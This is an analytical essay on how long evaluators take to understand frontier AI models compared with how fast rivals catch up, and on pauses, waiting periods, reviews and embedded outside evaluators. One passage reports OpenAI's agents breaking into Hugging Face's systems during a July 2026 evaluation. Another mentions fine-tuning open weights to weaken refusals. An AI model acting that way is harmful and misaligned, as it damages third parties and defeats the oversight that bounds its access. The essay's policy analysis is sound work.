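While evaluators are still building realistic tests for a leading model, its competitors are building models of similar ability. Let C be the number of months competitors take to catch up with the leading model, and U the number of months evaluators take to produce a reliable account of it. If U is larger than C, comparable models are in use for U − C months before that account appears.

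The table uses a short and a long value for each. Estimates of the catch-up time in 2026 range from about three to ten months. The short value of U is two months, roughly the time METR took to publish its more detailed studies of two Claude models. The long value, 12 months, is an assumption, though researchers took 20 months to publish a systematic measurement of GPT-3-style step-by-step reasoning.

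| | Reliable account after 2 months | Reliable account after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Followers match the model after 3 months | The account comes 1 month before the copies | Copies are in use for 9 months before the account |
| Followers match the model after 10 months | The account comes 8 months before the copies | Copies are in use for 2 months before the account |

This is only an illustration, because both delays vary between models and abilities. The result also depends a great deal on what counts as a reliable account. A score or a two-month study will probably be ready before the copies are, but an account that covers hidden abilities probably won't be.

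The first model is in public use for all U months, so the risk begins at its release. Copies then make any problem harder to correct. If testers find a serious fault in a closed model that has no equal, its maker can change or withdraw it, but if four companies offer something similar, all four may have to act. A study of the first model is also only a partial guide to the others. GLM-5.2's results in hacking tests showed that a follower can be closer to the leader in one kind of work than in another, so each follower's model needs its own tests.

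### How an evaluation goes out of date

Even if the testers finish first, their results describe what the model can do with the prompts, tools and further training available at the time. A new technique can later make the same model more capable, as chain-of-thought prompting did for the original GPT-3.

Suppose testers conclude that a model could do some dangerous task only with an improvement equivalent to five times its training compute. A single new method could provide that, since most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five. Most new methods won't provide that much, but testers can't know in advance which one will.

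Groups often pick up a published technique within weeks, so evaluations of many models can go out of date at about the same time. Suppose an important technique appeared every three months and retesting took two months. A model's published evaluation would then be current for only one month in three.

A company that runs a closed model can retest it, add a filter or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people use it. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, but anyone who had downloaded the January weights could go on running them. Users can also train an open-weight model further to weaken its refusals. U − C understates the problem for these models because people can keep using them after their flaws are known.

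### The dispute over wide release

Supporters of wide release argue that many users will find a model's abilities and faults sooner than a closed team can. GPT-3's users noticed step-by-step reasoning within about two months, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

Wide use can expose rare faults that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If a million users each have ten conversations a day, they will encounter it about 100 times on the first day.

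But most users who encounter a fault don't recognize it or don't tell anyone. If one in 1,000 reports it, the first report will take about ten days on average, and by then the fault will have appeared about 1,000 times. Critics of wide release therefore argue that it lets people discover a danger only after it can do harm. Someone who finds a dangerous ability may also prefer to use it without reporting it.

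Which side is right depends mostly on how much damage one occurrence can do. If the fault is a wrong date or clumsy code, finding it quickly is worth 1,000 occurrences. If the model can help someone break into a hospital's network, a few uses may do more damage than early discovery prevents. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way in November 2026, when, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, it postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak.

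Companies can also give a new model to a limited group first. This gets more people testing it, but the company loses some of its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that holding Mythos back from February to June 2026 had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

A model can also do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes growing concern to that incident and to preliminary evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Restricting public access would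 not have prevented the break-in, so laboratories also need to understand a model before their own staff use it widely.

### Delays, waits and reviews

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November, proposed a law and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

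The first is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft.

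The delay should have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' postponement, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and so does much of the progress. The group thinks its estimate is slightly too low, but even several times that would be a small delay. The delay does more to prevent copying, because better-protected weights are harder to steal. It doesn't directly help anyone understand existing models, although the extra safety staff might.

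Outsiders can't check the delay either. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause delays release, but its effect on U − C depends on who can use the model in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes a model in month 0, testers need six months with it, and followers need four months to match it. Some followers, such as those that rely on distillation, can't start until they can use the public model, while others work independently.

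| What the company does | Account ready | Copies by followers who need the public model | Copies by independent followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Waits three months, with testers inside from the start | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 4 |
| Waits three months, and testers wait too | Month 9 | Month 7 | Month 4 |

The account comes before some of the copies only in the second row, and those are the copies by followers who needed the public model. In the third row, the public gets the model later but knows no more about it at release, and independent followers have an even longer head start on the testers. A pause on release is therefore much more useful when outside evaluators already have access. Real followers probably fall between the two types, since they do their own research and may also learn from the leader's answers.

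Anthropic's third step is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

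Researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would make research 25% faster, they get as much done in 14 days with the old model as they would in about 11 with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back about three days. But these losses add up, because every new frontier model has a wait and each delay also holds up the models that follow.

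Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. These estimates all depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research.

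Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so a study of that length could fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Either wait would speed up understanding only if testers used the time.

OpenAI's approach makes the next step depend on evidence instead of a number of days. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration. On 18 November, it set out different safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a review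 before it moves from one stage to the next.

Such reviews can delay a release, and they give the company a reason to understand the model sooner, because a team needs evidence to go ahead. A fixed wait, by contrast, ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The weakness of staged reviews is that OpenAI judges its own evidence, which outsiders may not see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes of Amodei's proposed law that the main companies already test their models before release, so the hard part is making sure that a bad result has consequences.

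### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Placing outside evaluators inside a company is the measure most clearly aimed at the lag in understanding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the goal as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about the company's systems. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's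 August risk report, needs approval to publish.

An investigation at OpenAI shows why longer access is valuable. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

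OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the terms of the four agreements, mostly as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
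| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

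The assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded in the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

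Both programmes should still shorten the lag, because evaluators can start before a model's release and see records that customers can't. But insiders may come to understand new models much sooner than the public does. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's board committee on safety will get the complete findings, while the public gets a report that leaves out internal models and possibly other confidential details.

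The number of people is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called METR's access a real step but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that some things would go unreviewed. That seems right for a complete audit, but six people with good access can do a lot on a few specific questions, as METR's four-person study of Anthropic's research showed.

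### What a pause gives to rivals

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. The company may also lose the income that pays for its safety work, and a rival that overtakes it may be less careful.

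Amodei replies that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can protect it by controlling chip exports and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. To address competition at home, he wants rules that bind every frontier company. He also argues that good practices spread through competition for staff. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. This is his own account, and a rival can copy a popular practice while leaving out the expensive parts.

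Anthropic's training delay may also set it back less than the objection assumes. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, rivals gain about that much time in the race towards them. Critics who measure the delay by when those capabilities arrive can't fairly call it both trivial and a big help to competitors. Anthropic could still lose more commercially, because a product based on the new model may come out six weeks later.

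Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is far too small. He thinks getting the risks very low would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead.

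A company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can test a model before release without falling behind. With a three-month lead, it could finish a two-month study first and still be ahead. If the study took a year, the company would fall behind unless its rivals waited too.
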